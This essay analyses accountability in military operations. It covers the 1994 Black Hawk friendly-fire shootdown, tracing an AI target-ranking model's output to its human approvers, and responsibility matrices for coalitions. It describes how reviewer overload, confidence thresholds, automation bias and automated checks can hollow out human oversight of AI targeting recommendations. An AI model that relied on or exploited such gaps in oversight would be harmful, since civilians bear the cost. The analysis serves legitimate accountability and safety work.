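The GAO review and a 2002 study, Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, make it possible to compare what each person controlled with what he knew:

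| Post | Authority | Knowledge or belief |
|---|---|---|
| Lead F-15 pilot | Led the two fighters | Thought the helicopters were Iraqi |
| Wingman | Could have challenged the identification | Had seen two helicopters but had not identified them |
| En route controller, on the AWACS | Was handling the helicopters | Thought they were near the edge of the zone |
| Zone controller, on the AWACS | Was handling the fighters | Had not received the helicopters from the en route controller |
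| Airborne Command Element, on the AWACS | Could stop the attack | Knew of the interception, suspected an Iraqi trap and thought the pilots had not yet committed to attack |
| Task force commander | Commanded both the air and Army components | Thought all fighter squadrons received the helicopters' schedules |

The officer who could stop the attack and the controller who had been talking to the helicopters were on the same aircraft, but neither warned the fighters. Under the five-question test for accountability, the officer had the authority and the controller had at least some of the knowledge.

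### Faults that a map can reveal

In 1994, the helicopters and fighters belonged to two chains of command that met only at the task force commander, who had a whole task force to run and shared its leadership with a Turkish co-commander. The two chains had few links at lower levels. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody from the helicopter detachment had attended the air component's weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. The daily flying order listed the helicopters' times only "as required". A map of authority makes such distant connections easy to find, because a reader can follow the lines up from two units that need to coordinate and count the steps to a shared superior.

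The commander of the air component also commanded two wings, so in practice, according to the task force commander, the director of operations ran the component. The fighters formally answered to the component commander, but from day to day they answered to the director of operations. The wingman was the commander of the F-15 squadron, but in the air that day he was following a captain.

Provide Comfort also depended on a body that nobody in the operation could give orders to. The task force commander noticed that his staff included no F-15 pilots and thought this might leave the F-15 detachment poorly supervised. He asked the commander of the 17th Air Force several times for an F-15 pilot but was told none could be spared. On a map, such a body appears as an organisation with supply lines into the operation but no command line from it. An intelligence agency would usually look the same.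 The mapper should follow the agency's own chain upwards to someone who can give it orders, even if that person is a minister in another country.

Another fault is a duty assigned to a unit that has moved or a post that no longer exists. The task force had issued its operations plan in July 1991. After the mission changed that September, the task force reorganised and abolished the post responsible for communication between the Army's coordination centre and the air component, but it didn't replace the post or update the plan. Anyone reading the plan in 1994 could have concluded that someone was still doing the job. The first step of the mapping procedure therefore requires a name beside every post, so that the mapper can identify duties that no one holds.

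Practice can depart from written procedure even when every post is filled. The AWACS crew was supposed to hand each aircraft from the en route controller to the zone controller when it entered the zone. Crews habitually skipped this step for helicopters, probably because the helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers seemed inefficient. Helicopter crews routinely used the identification code for outside the zone while flying inside it, and other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that nobody had said this was wrong. The helicopters' early entry was an authorised exception to the rule that fighters must search the zone first, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it.

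A map drawn only from documents cannot show where practice has drifted from them. The mapper has to compare the lines on the map with actual traffic, for instance by reading a week's messages. Unused lines and regular traffic where no line exists are both warnings. Briefings are a poor substitute for the full rules because people simplify the rules when briefing them. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, quotes the Secretary of the Air Force writing in 1993 that for such missions "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient." According to Leveson and colleagues, by the time of the shootdown, briefings covered only a simplified version of the rules of engagement, and some pilots did not know everything they had to consider before attacking.

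The pilots should also have reported the unidentified helicopters to the Airborne Command Element, the officer whose decisions were final under the written airspace order. About a week earlier, some F-15 pilots had at first ignored this officer's instruction to break off an interception, and the director of operations had told the squadron's representative that pilots had to follow the order. But a former head of the air component testified to investigators that the Airborne Command Element "had no decision-making authority". Since even a former commander could get this wrong, the question in step five is worth asking before an operation begins.

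### Who answered for the deaths

An Air Force accident board heard from 137 witnesses and reported within six weeks. It described a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the pilots' misidentification. It also accepted the former commander's claim about the Airborne Command Element, because it believed all authority over air operations came from the air component's commander. GAO found that the board had evidence to the contrary, including testimony from the director of operations, who had delegated the authority himself. The official account therefore misstated a line of authority. GAO thought a more complete record might have influenced later disciplinary decisions, though it would not have changed the board's view of the cause.

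Two Air Force commands then investigated 14 officers for possible offences. One investigated the AWACS crew and related officers and gathered new testimony, while the other investigated the pilots and task force officials and relied on the accident board's interviews. The second command's first inquiry officer commanded the wing that included the pilots' squadron.

The two sets of proceedings divided responsibility in a way that left little basis for criminal prosecution. The inquiry into the AWACS officers advised against charging them with negligent homicide, because the pilots' misidentification was an independent and unforeseeable act. The wingman was charged with it, but the investigating officer recommended dismissal. The officer thought that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered a request to confirm the identification, and that this relieved the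 wingman of his duty to identify the helicopters himself. The lead pilot, who received a letter of reprimand, testified at the wingman's hearing under immunity, so prosecutors could not have used that testimony against him.

Only one officer, Captain Jim Wang, went before a court-martial. He was the AWACS senior director, who supervised the controllers, and the court acquitted him of dereliction of duty. Most of the other officers received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action. After a congressional hearing in 1995, the Air Force barred both pilots from flying duties for three years and three AWACS crew members, including Wang, from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

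The pilots had to explain themselves to several bodies and suffered consequences, so the lack of a conviction does not by itself mean there was an accountability gap. The missing link between the Army and the air component makes a stronger case for one. An Army lawyer considered whether the task force's chief of staff, an Army colonel, was responsible for the breakdown in staff communication. The lawyer recommended no action, partly because nobody had directed the colonel to check how information reached the air component and he had no specific reason to ask. This seems fair to the colonel, but it means that no one answered for a duty that had had no holder since 1991.

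The Defense Department also limited outside scrutiny by refusing to let GAO interview the officers who had run the disciplinary process. It argued that congressional intrusion would endanger the independence of military justice. GAO found no evidence of improper influence from above but could not rule it out.

Several of the corrective measures changed how authority and coordination were organized. The task force gave the air component a commander with no other job, added an F-15 pilot to its staff and put the helicopters' flight times in the daily order. It also fitted the Black Hawks with radios that could reach the fighters.

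### Two explanations of one accident

The best-known book on the shootdown is *Friendly Fire* by Scott Snook, a US Army officer and West Point professor who had been a victim of friendly fire. Snook explains the events at the level of individuals, then groups, then organisations, and connects the levels through what he calls "practical drift", the slow separation of practice from written procedure. He concludes that people behaved much as theory would predict and that the shootdown was a normal accident in a highly reliable organisation.

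Leveson and her colleagues use a different method, control-structure analysis. It treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints, the conditions a system must maintain to prevent harm. The analyst first draws the hierarchy of control, in this case from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the aircraft, with separate lines for control and communication. For each level, the analyst states the constraint it had to enforce and identifies the control actions that were missing or inadequate. The analyst explains these failures, for example by a false belief about the situation, poor feedback or confusion between two controllers, and then moves up a level to ask why the people there allowed the problem.

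For the F-15 pilots, the method starts with a constraint that they must be able to identify every aircraft in the zone. They failed partly because they believed no friendly helicopters were there. Higher up, the task force commander believed the pilots had the helicopters' schedules because he had seen the schedules at briefings of the F-16 squadron he flew with. He did not know that the F-16 squadron's leader had gone out of his way to obtain them, which the F-15 squadron had not done.

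Snook and Leveson and colleagues disagree about why the AWACS controllers never handed over the helicopters. According to Leveson and colleagues, Snook blames a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. They reply that crews normally skipped the handover even when the controllers sat side by side. Their explanation seems better, although they accept that controllers sitting together might have talked more. The disagreement matters for the map because Snook's explanation implies that an informal link usually worked but failed that day, while theirs implies that there was never a dependable link.

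Snook's and Leveson's methods largely complement each other. Snook's better explains how sensible shortcuts accumulated until they became dangerous, while Leveson's better identifies the level of command that should have noticed. Leveson's method also produces a long list of things to fix, whereas an Air Force task force blamed two breakdowns in crew performance and decided that the incident did not indicate a larger problem. *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems* (Blane, Rafferty and Stanton, 2012) later used the case to compare several methods of accident analysis. Leveson's method also works across national lines. McCarthy's *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* applies it to a 2003 accident involving an American Patriot missile battery and a British Tornado aircraft.

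Neither account tries to decide who should answer for the deaths, and Leveson and her colleagues say their model is not meant to determine blame. An authority map also shows who had the power and the duty to correct each weakness. That person is often well above the people who made the last mistake, and may be hard to identify in advance. Provide Comfort had flown for more than 1,000 days without a major accident, and local workarounds had hidden the problems from senior commanders. A good safety record is therefore weak grounds for leaving an old map unchanged, particularly after a reorganisation like the one in 1991.

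## Following an AI output to the person who approves it

An authority map of the clinic strike should include the company's ranking model, but in a different shape from the boxes for officers and agencies. The model holds no post, and nobody can question or discipline it, so a trace that stops there hasn't found anyone accountable. The mapper should write four names beside it: the person who accepted it into service, the person who can change its settings, the person who can switch it off, and the engineer who released the current version. Lines show data going into the model and out to every screen and database that receives its results.

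A single shape still hides a lot. By the time the clinic appeared near the top of the list, people in several places had made choices that affected its position, some of them years earlier. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, divide the life of a military AI system into planning, design, development and deployment. They draw on an engineering framework in which transfers of responsibility and knowledge recur throughout that life. Tracing one output takes finer steps:

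| Step | Choice | Who usually makes it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | Which records to release, and how old they may be | Supplying agency | Release note with dates and sources |
| Labelling | What counts as a command post in the training examples | Annotators, following the company's guide | The guide and each annotator's labels |
| Training | Which examples to use, and which errors to penalise most | Company engineers | Training log and dataset version |
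| Acceptance testing | Where to test, and how many errors to tolerate | Buying government's test team | Test report |
| Configuration | Which data feeds, areas and target types to include | Headquarters administrators, often with company staff | Settings file and change log |
| Confidence threshold | The score at which a building goes on the list | Targeting staff, or the company by default | A number in the settings, often without a reason |
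| Update | When to install a new version, and whether to retest | Company and system owner | Version number and release notes |
| Output and display | What an officer sees beside each building | Interface designers | A saved copy of the screen, if anyone kept one |
| Approval | Approve, reject or ask for more | Reviewer, then commander | Name, time and decision |

### How the clinic could rise up the list

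Suppose the annotators learned to label a building as a command post if it had radio masts and steady vehicle traffic. A clinic with an aerial and ambulances would look much the same. If two annotators disagreed about such a building, their disagreement would be useful evidence for an investigator, but only if the company had kept both labels.

Acceptance testing might not expose the problem. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a military operating environment, and that simulations can't fully reproduce battle conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Current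 models are far better, but a test report still needs to state where the test took place, because a good result in open desert is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a crowded town.

Whoever sets the model's confidence threshold also determines how much work the reviewers get. Suppose a hypothetical area has 10,000 buildings, of which 50 are command posts. At a strict threshold, the model flags 45 of the 50 and 1% of the other 9,950. That produces a list of about 145 buildings, fewer than a third of which are command posts. At a looser threshold, it flags 48 of the 50 and 4% of the rest, for a list of about 446, of which roughly one in nine is a command post. Loosening the threshold therefore finds three more command posts but gives the reviewers about 300 more buildings that are not command posts.

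The scores are easy to misread. A score of 0.71 can be read as a 71% chance only if someone has checked that about 71% of buildings with that score were command posts. Engineers call this property calibration, and a model can become poorly calibrated on new terrain or with records in a new format. If the display turns every score above 0.7 into a red "high confidence" symbol, the officer can't tell a score of 0.71 from one of 0.99.

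Updates can change all of this after testing. Assaad and Dorsey argue that one legal review before deployment is no longer enough for software that keeps changing. They also warn of "intention creep", citing Maven, whose operators experimented with the original video tool and repurposed it for targeting. If the company built the ranking to help analysts decide where to point a camera, nobody may have tested it as a way to choose buildings to bomb. The map should therefore record the system's approved use next to its version number.

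### What a copy leaves out

Nation B's pilot doesn't fly with the coalition's ranked list. Someone has to transfer the target into nation B's own planning system, which might have fewer fields:

| Information | Coalition headquarters | Nation B's system after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Possible command post | Command post |
| Score | 0.71, with "clinic" second at 0.22 | No field |
| Source | Nation A's record, six years old, and a recent image | "Coalition headquarters" |
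| Model | Version and threshold | No field |

Everyone in this example copied the information correctly. The word "possible" disappeared because nation B's menu of target types doesn't include it, and there was nowhere to record the second-best answer, which happened to be right. Nation B's officers now have a firm statement from a headquarters they trust. Some information may also be left out deliberately, since nation A might share its records only if partners never learn their source.

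The copy can then look like independent confirmation. An analyst in nation B searches the national files for a second source and finds a report that describes the building as a barracks. Nation A supplied that report years ago, and it rests on the same faulty record. The analyst tells the coalition that nation B's intelligence supports this description, and the headquarters becomes more confident. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. One remedy is to give each original record a serial number that stays on every copy, so that staff can see when two reports share an origin. The number needn't reveal anything about nation A's source.

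American strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024 show how hard it can be to trace an output's origin afterwards. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." According to Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged using Maven in individual strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that had killed civilians in Iraq that year, the department said it couldn't determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If so, an investigator couldn't tell whether the steps in the first table applied.

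A shared platform should reduce this kind of loss. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems and that Maven now puts them into one workflow, KTVZ reported. Staff could lose a date or a caveat in each manual transfer. The benefit ends when an output leaves the platform for a national system, a slide or a radio message, so the mapper should check those transfers most closely.

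### Could the approver judge?

The path ends with a reviewer who has a queue of nominations. Suppose the coalition's system produces 40 nominations an hour and three reviewers divide them up. Together they have 180 minutes of reviewing time per hour, so they can spend an average of 180 ÷ 40 = 4.5 minutes on each nomination.

A proper check might involve opening the imagery, finding the age of the building record, searching the no-strike list and looking for an independent source. If that takes 12 minutes, three reviewers can check 15 nominations an hour between them. To check 40 an hour, the headquarters would need eight reviewers.

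The average also overstates the time available for each target, because targets arrive in bursts. If 30 of the 40 arrive in the first 20 minutes and can't wait, the reviewers have two minutes for each. The commander may have even less time, since one person reading 40 files an hour has 90 seconds for each.

The three reviewers could give every nomination about a third of a proper check, or they could check 15 properly and approve the other 25 unread. If they choose the second course, they will probably check the low-scoring nominations, so the clinic, which scored well, would be approved unread. They could also hold back the 25 until someone has time to check them. Only this course would give every approval a proper check, but it would make an expensive system look slow.

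Forty an hour is a realistic rate. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign in Iran, or about 42 an hour. Just Security describes this as ten times what the military could process before Maven. The comparison is loose, because presumably far more than three people reviewed those targets and some may have been on file before the war. Strikes in that period also hit a school in Minab, apparently after the process failed to catch outdated intelligence.

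### The responsibility vacuum

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make a general argument from this kind of arithmetic. They consider software companies where AI agents write code, automated tests check it and a human approves each change. They say a decision falls into a responsibility vacuum when it takes effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity here means being able to work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system processed those inputs and how the decision could be wrong.

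They call the rate at which decisions arrive G, and the rate at which a person can properly check them H. While G is no greater than H, the reviewer can understand each decision. As G rises above H, the reviewer has less time for each one. Once G exceeds H by some factor, which depends on the difficulty of the decisions and the reviewers' expertise and tools, the reviewer approves decisions based on substitutes, such as a row of passed tests, instead of checking them. For the three reviewers, G is 40 and H is 15.

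The argument assumes that:

1. the number of decisions can outgrow any fixed number of reviewers;
2. a person must formally approve each one;
3. nobody has the job of answering for a whole batch of decisions;
4. the organisation prefers speed to careful checking;
5. responsibility attaches to single decisions, and not to the batch or the system.

A headquarters could remove the first condition by limiting the system to 15 target nominations an hour. Romanchuk and Bondar say that better tools and training only postpone the problem, which is true as long as nothing limits the rate of nominations. The third and fifth conditions are harder to remove. Making a senior officer answer for the whole day's list, including its error rate, would be useful in addition to individual checks. It would be a poor replacement for them, though, and Assaad and Dorsey insist that commanders remain responsible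 for verifying targets.

Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks can make matters worse, because the reviewer has more reassuring signals to read in the same amount of time and so spends less of it on the underlying evidence. In the headquarters, software might compare each nomination with the no-strike list and show a green tick. The clinic would get a tick, because the bad record that put it among the targets also kept it off the no-strike list. Still, the automatic comparison could save the reviewer three minutes for something else. The paper contains no measurements to show which effect is larger.

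Their claim that checking collapses at a threshold also seems too strong. A sensible reviewer with 4.5 minutes would do the quickest and most revealing checks first. Looking up the age of nation A's record might take thirty seconds and would have raised a doubt about the clinic. Review may therefore get worse gradually, and a headquarters could measure how quickly by timing its reviewers and counting the errors they miss.

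The definition also fits armies poorly, because commanders have always relied on staff who know more than they do about particular targets. If only the commander can stop an attack, there may never be one person with both the authority to stop it and an understanding of the target, however slowly the nominations arrive. Giving the reviewer the power to block a target would give one person both, and time would then be the remaining concern on the five-question test for accountability.

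### How people respond to a machine's advice

Even an approver with enough time may defer to the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied how people's background in AI affected their willingness to follow its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military scenario, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected whether people followed the advice.

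The experiment tested members of the public rather than targeting officers. People have also become much more familiar with AI since then, so the curve may have moved. If it still holds, a short introductory course could make officers more inclined to defer to AI.

A later experiment came closer to a decision to kill. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then classified an unmarked image from memory and decided whether to fire on it. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

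The participants couldn't go back to the images, so they had some reason to defer to an adviser they believed competent. A reviewer who has imagery and 12 minutes is in a stronger position than they were, but one who has two minutes and a red symbol is closer to their situation. An officer who knows that the system has usually been right has even more reason to defer.

Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an event, in people who give or follow orders to harm someone. In a 2016 study, participants pressed a key that could give another person a painful shock, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when an action feels like their own. Participants who acted under orders perceived longer delays than those who chose freely, which suggests that the orders weakened their sense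 of agency. A 2018 experiment found a similar weakening in people who gave an order for someone else to carry out.

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar and colleagues added a person who only relayed the command. Commanders and intermediaries had a similar sense of agency. When they saw the victim receive a shock, brain scans showed equally low activity in regions linked to empathy in both groups, and less than in people who delivered the shock themselves. Most people on a targeting staff are also intermediaries, passing on work that others start and finish.

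These laboratory studies used mild shocks, and psychologists dispute whether the perceived delay measures agency. Feeling less involved is no excuse before a court or a superior officer. But a reviewer who doesn't feel that a strike is partly their own has less reason to hold up the queue.

### The nearest person takes the blame

If the clinic burns, the log will contain the name of the reviewer who approved the AI output after four and a half minutes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who takes the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it, protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

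One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and let out cooling water. A control-panel light led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, which were real, but the designers had also chosen what the light would mean. A "high confidence" symbol beside a clinic could mislead a reviewer in much the same way.

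The idea can also be used as an excuse. A reviewer who had 12 minutes, saw that the record was six years old and approved the target anyway shouldn't be able to blame the interface. To tell the cases apart, an investigator can ask how many files the reviewer had that hour, which documents the reviewer opened, how often reviewers in that office rejected a nomination, and how their superiors reacted when they did. These questions matter because, as Romanchuk and Bondar observe, an approval based on real inspection looks the same in the records as one based on a glance at the test results.

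If the reviewer had no fair chance to judge, the five questions apply next to whoever set the threshold that produced 40 nominations an hour and to whoever decided that three reviewers were enough. These people may have worked in different offices, for different governments, without knowing each other's numbers, but they probably had far more time to think than the reviewer's four minutes.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

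*Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), recounts a strike in Syria in October 2019. While American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends were killed. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

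The software found a vehicle. Someone still had to judge that the people inside were a threat, and the published account doesn't explain how the commander reached that judgement. An investigator would want to know whether the alert labelled the vehicle as hostile or only as a vehicle.

Shabibi then considers a larger set of strikes. According to Manson's reporting, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, and its models had first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Colin Carroll, who led the work of integrating Maven, described the country to her as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Shabibi compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, and the last row follows from them:

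| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The increase in strikes doesn't rule out a role for Maven, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

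It doesn't prove that Maven was responsible either. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the deaths in both rows without any AI. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that firm conclusions are "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

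The numbers are also small and uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so one or two bad attacks could noticeably shift the earlier figures. Airwars grades its reports by the strength of their sources and counts a death as "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and American forces probably or certainly operated nearby. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 deaths over its whole record that were either "fair" or confirmed by the United States. The official count was far lower and would leave almost nothing to compare. As of February 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020).

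The title of The Intercept's investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about timing. Shabibi's more careful finding is that there is no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. To test either claim, a researcher would need a list of strikes that records whether Maven's output contributed to each one, and could then compare strikes with and without it under the same rules of engagement.

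Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company's published reply does not address the Somalia figures. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

### The September 2026 hearing and the Pentagon's case

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, heard evidence on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or a supplier. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses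 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Three months earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had described how armed forces were bringing AI into choosing targets, deciding how much force to use and judging likely civilian casualties.

The military usually says that a person decides. During the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video statement carried by Newswav that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports the process of attack or controls it. Retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI to help select targets because it can go through huge amounts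 of data much faster than people.

Cooper's assurance answers the question about authority. The witnesses doubted whether the person with authority can judge, so he and they could both be right about the same headquarters. Deptula's distinction is harder to apply to the three reviewers and their 40 nominations. The software only supports the reviewers, but its ranking effectively determines the outcome in the 25 cases they have no time to check.

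The Pentagon could make a better argument from its own figures. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) said that Maven had more than 50,000 users and had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Much of the saving could have come from tasks that were never safeguards, such as moving detections by hand between systems. Each target might now get a longer check than it did before Maven if commanders gave reviewers the saved time, or a shorter one if they used it to approve more targets. Comparing the number of nominations per reviewer per hour before and after Maven would show which happened.

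## Finding gaps before an operation with a responsibility matrix and rehearsed failures

Most of the weaknesses that put the clinic on the target list existed before anyone planned to attack it. The building record was old, someone had set the model's threshold, and the headquarters had too few reviewers. The planning staff could have used a responsibility matrix, a table that lists decisions against roles, to ask who would have to answer for each of these.

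The best-known responsibility matrix is RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted and informed). In Temple University's *What RACI Stands For* (2025), the responsible people do the work, and the accountable person approves it and owns the outcome. Those consulted give advice, and those informed hear about the result. Several people can do the work, but each task should have only one accountable person, because two could each leave a problem to the other.

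### Building a matrix across organisations

*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang et al., 2025) lists the people involved across the top of the table and the scenarios down the side, with one of the four roles in each cell. In a coalition, the harder work is choosing the scenarios and finding out whether other organisations agree with the roles assigned.

Each row of the matrix should be a decision that someone could have made differently. "The model" is too broad for a row, because one organisation might choose its version while another sets its limits. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) separates control over versions, which includes when to upgrade and whether to go back to an earlier version, from control over constraints, which includes thresholds and permitted uses. If a supplier holds both, a state can keep a person formally in charge of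 every strike while the supplier effectively determines that person's options.

Once the staff have a list of decisions, they can build the matrix in four steps:

1. Send the list to every organisation on the authority map, including the company. Ask each to fill in its own copy without seeing the others.
2. Require a post and the name of its current holder in each cell. "Headquarters" or "the company" is not enough.
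3. Merge the copies. Count a post as accountable only if the post's own organisation entered it.
4. Look for rows with no accountable post, rows with more than one, and rows whose accountable person fails a question of the accountability test.

A responsibility matrix that one headquarters draws up alone can look complete and still be wrong. For example, the headquarters might write "the company" beside the threshold because the number looks technical, while the company would write "the customer" because the number affects whom the customer attacks. They would find out that neither accepts the job only by comparing their copies.

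The choice of columns can also hide a gap. In a non-military example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a rewritten matrix. The original assigned twelve activities to seven roles. The new one assigned seven functions to four institutional layers, which made it obvious that the external layer was accountable for nothing and consulted on nothing, even though it ultimately received every record. A coalition's matrix of decisions can similarly easily omit the parliaments, courts and inspectors who may later demand an explanation, because they make none of the decisions. The staff should therefore name, beside each accountable post, the forum that can question its holder.

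### Three nations and twelve decisions

In this version of the clinic case, nation A runs the coalition's classified network, and its intelligence agency supplies the building records. Nation C bought the ranking model from the company and lent it to the headquarters (HQ). Nation B flies the aircraft. The HQ has trained its officers on the model's weaknesses and limited the model to 15 nominations an hour, so its three reviewers have time to check each one.

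The matrix below has a column for each of the four kinds of involvement, because the usual letters would be easy to confuse with the names of the nations. "Acts" replaces "responsible".

| | Decision | Acts | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admit a data source | Data manager, HQ | Intelligence chief, HQ | Agency, nation A | Company |
| 2 | Accept the model | Test team, nation C | Programme director, nation C | Company | Commander, HQ |
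| 3 | Set its threshold | Company technician | Nobody | Targeting staff, HQ | Nobody |
| 4 | Release an update | Company engineers | Programme director, nation C; network director, nation A | Test team, nation C | Targeting staff, HQ |
| 5 | Enter a target | Analyst, HQ | Head of target development, HQ | Agency, nation A | Targeting staff, HQ |
| 6 | Recheck the entry's age | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
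| 7 | Accept the nomination | Reviewer, HQ | Reviewer, HQ | Legal adviser, HQ | Commander, HQ |
| 8 | Approve the harm estimate | Weapons analyst, HQ | Head of harm estimates, HQ | Legal adviser, HQ | Commander, HQ |
| 9 | Give national consent | National staff, nation B | National approval authority, nation B | Government of nation B | Commander, HQ |
| 10 | Approve the strike | Targeting staff, HQ | Commander, HQ | Legal adviser, HQ | All three nations |
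| 11 | Release the weapon | Pilot, nation B | Pilot, nation B | Air controller | Commander, HQ |
| 12 | Assess harm | Assessment team, HQ | Head of harm assessment, HQ | Squadron, nation B | All three nations |

The same person can both act and be accountable, like the reviewer in row 7. The pilot in row 11 is accountable for releasing the weapon or aborting, given what is visible from the cockpit, but not for the choice of target.

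The "accountable" column is empty in rows 3 and 6. The company's technician entered a threshold of 0.7 during installation because it was the default. An investigator would trace the number to the technician through the settings file, but the technician could truthfully say that nobody had asked for a different one.

Row 6 is worse because nobody does the work at all. Nation A's agency checks a record when it releases it, and the headquarters checks an entry when an analyst makes it, but neither rechecks an entry that has been in the database for four years. No log would reveal the omission, because a missed check creates no record.

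A check for rows with more than one name finds row 4, but two names don't always indicate a fault. Nation A's network director might decide only whether an update is safe to install on the network, while nation C's programme director decides whether the model still ranks buildings accurately. In that case the row is too broad and should be split in two. The row does show a fault if both directors say they approve the whole update, but each tells the staff that the other's office retests the rankings, and neither office has done so.

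The remaining nine rows each have one accountable post, so the staff ask each holder the five questions about authority, knowledge, time and means, records, and a forum. Eight holders pass. The ninth, the head of harm assessment, has the authority, enough time, a filing system and a superior who asks questions, but nation B doesn't share its strike video or its pilots' reports. If villagers said the building was a clinic, this officer would have to judge the claim without the best evidence of what the bomb hit.

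This fault is the easiest to miss because the cell is filled in and everyone agrees with the entry. The officer might say yes to the question about knowledge, assuming that nation B would share its files after a serious incident. A better check is to ask the officer to open nation B's video of last week's training flight.

### What official checklists ask

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) already offers its AI projects much of this. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, its toolkit for responsible AI (RAI) uses a RASCI matrix, which adds a "supporting" role. The toolkit also includes a question about whether supplier and buyer have agreed, for each scenario, who is responsible and who is accountable if an externally supplied system goes wrong. Answering that question would have exposed the disagreement over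 the threshold.

CDAO's *responsibility flows questionnaire* goes into more detail, asking who decides to retrain a model, return to an earlier version or switch it off. For changes during development, it asks whether the designated person has the authority to order corrections, can see all the system's inputs and outputs, and has arranged for a successor. The same questions would suit the head of harm assessment. But for commanders and operators, the questionnaire asks only whether "accountability flows" exist.

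CDAO wrote the toolkit for the US defence department. It prompts project teams to consider risks to allies, but an American project manager can't fill in a cell of the responsibility matrix on behalf of nation A's intelligence agency.

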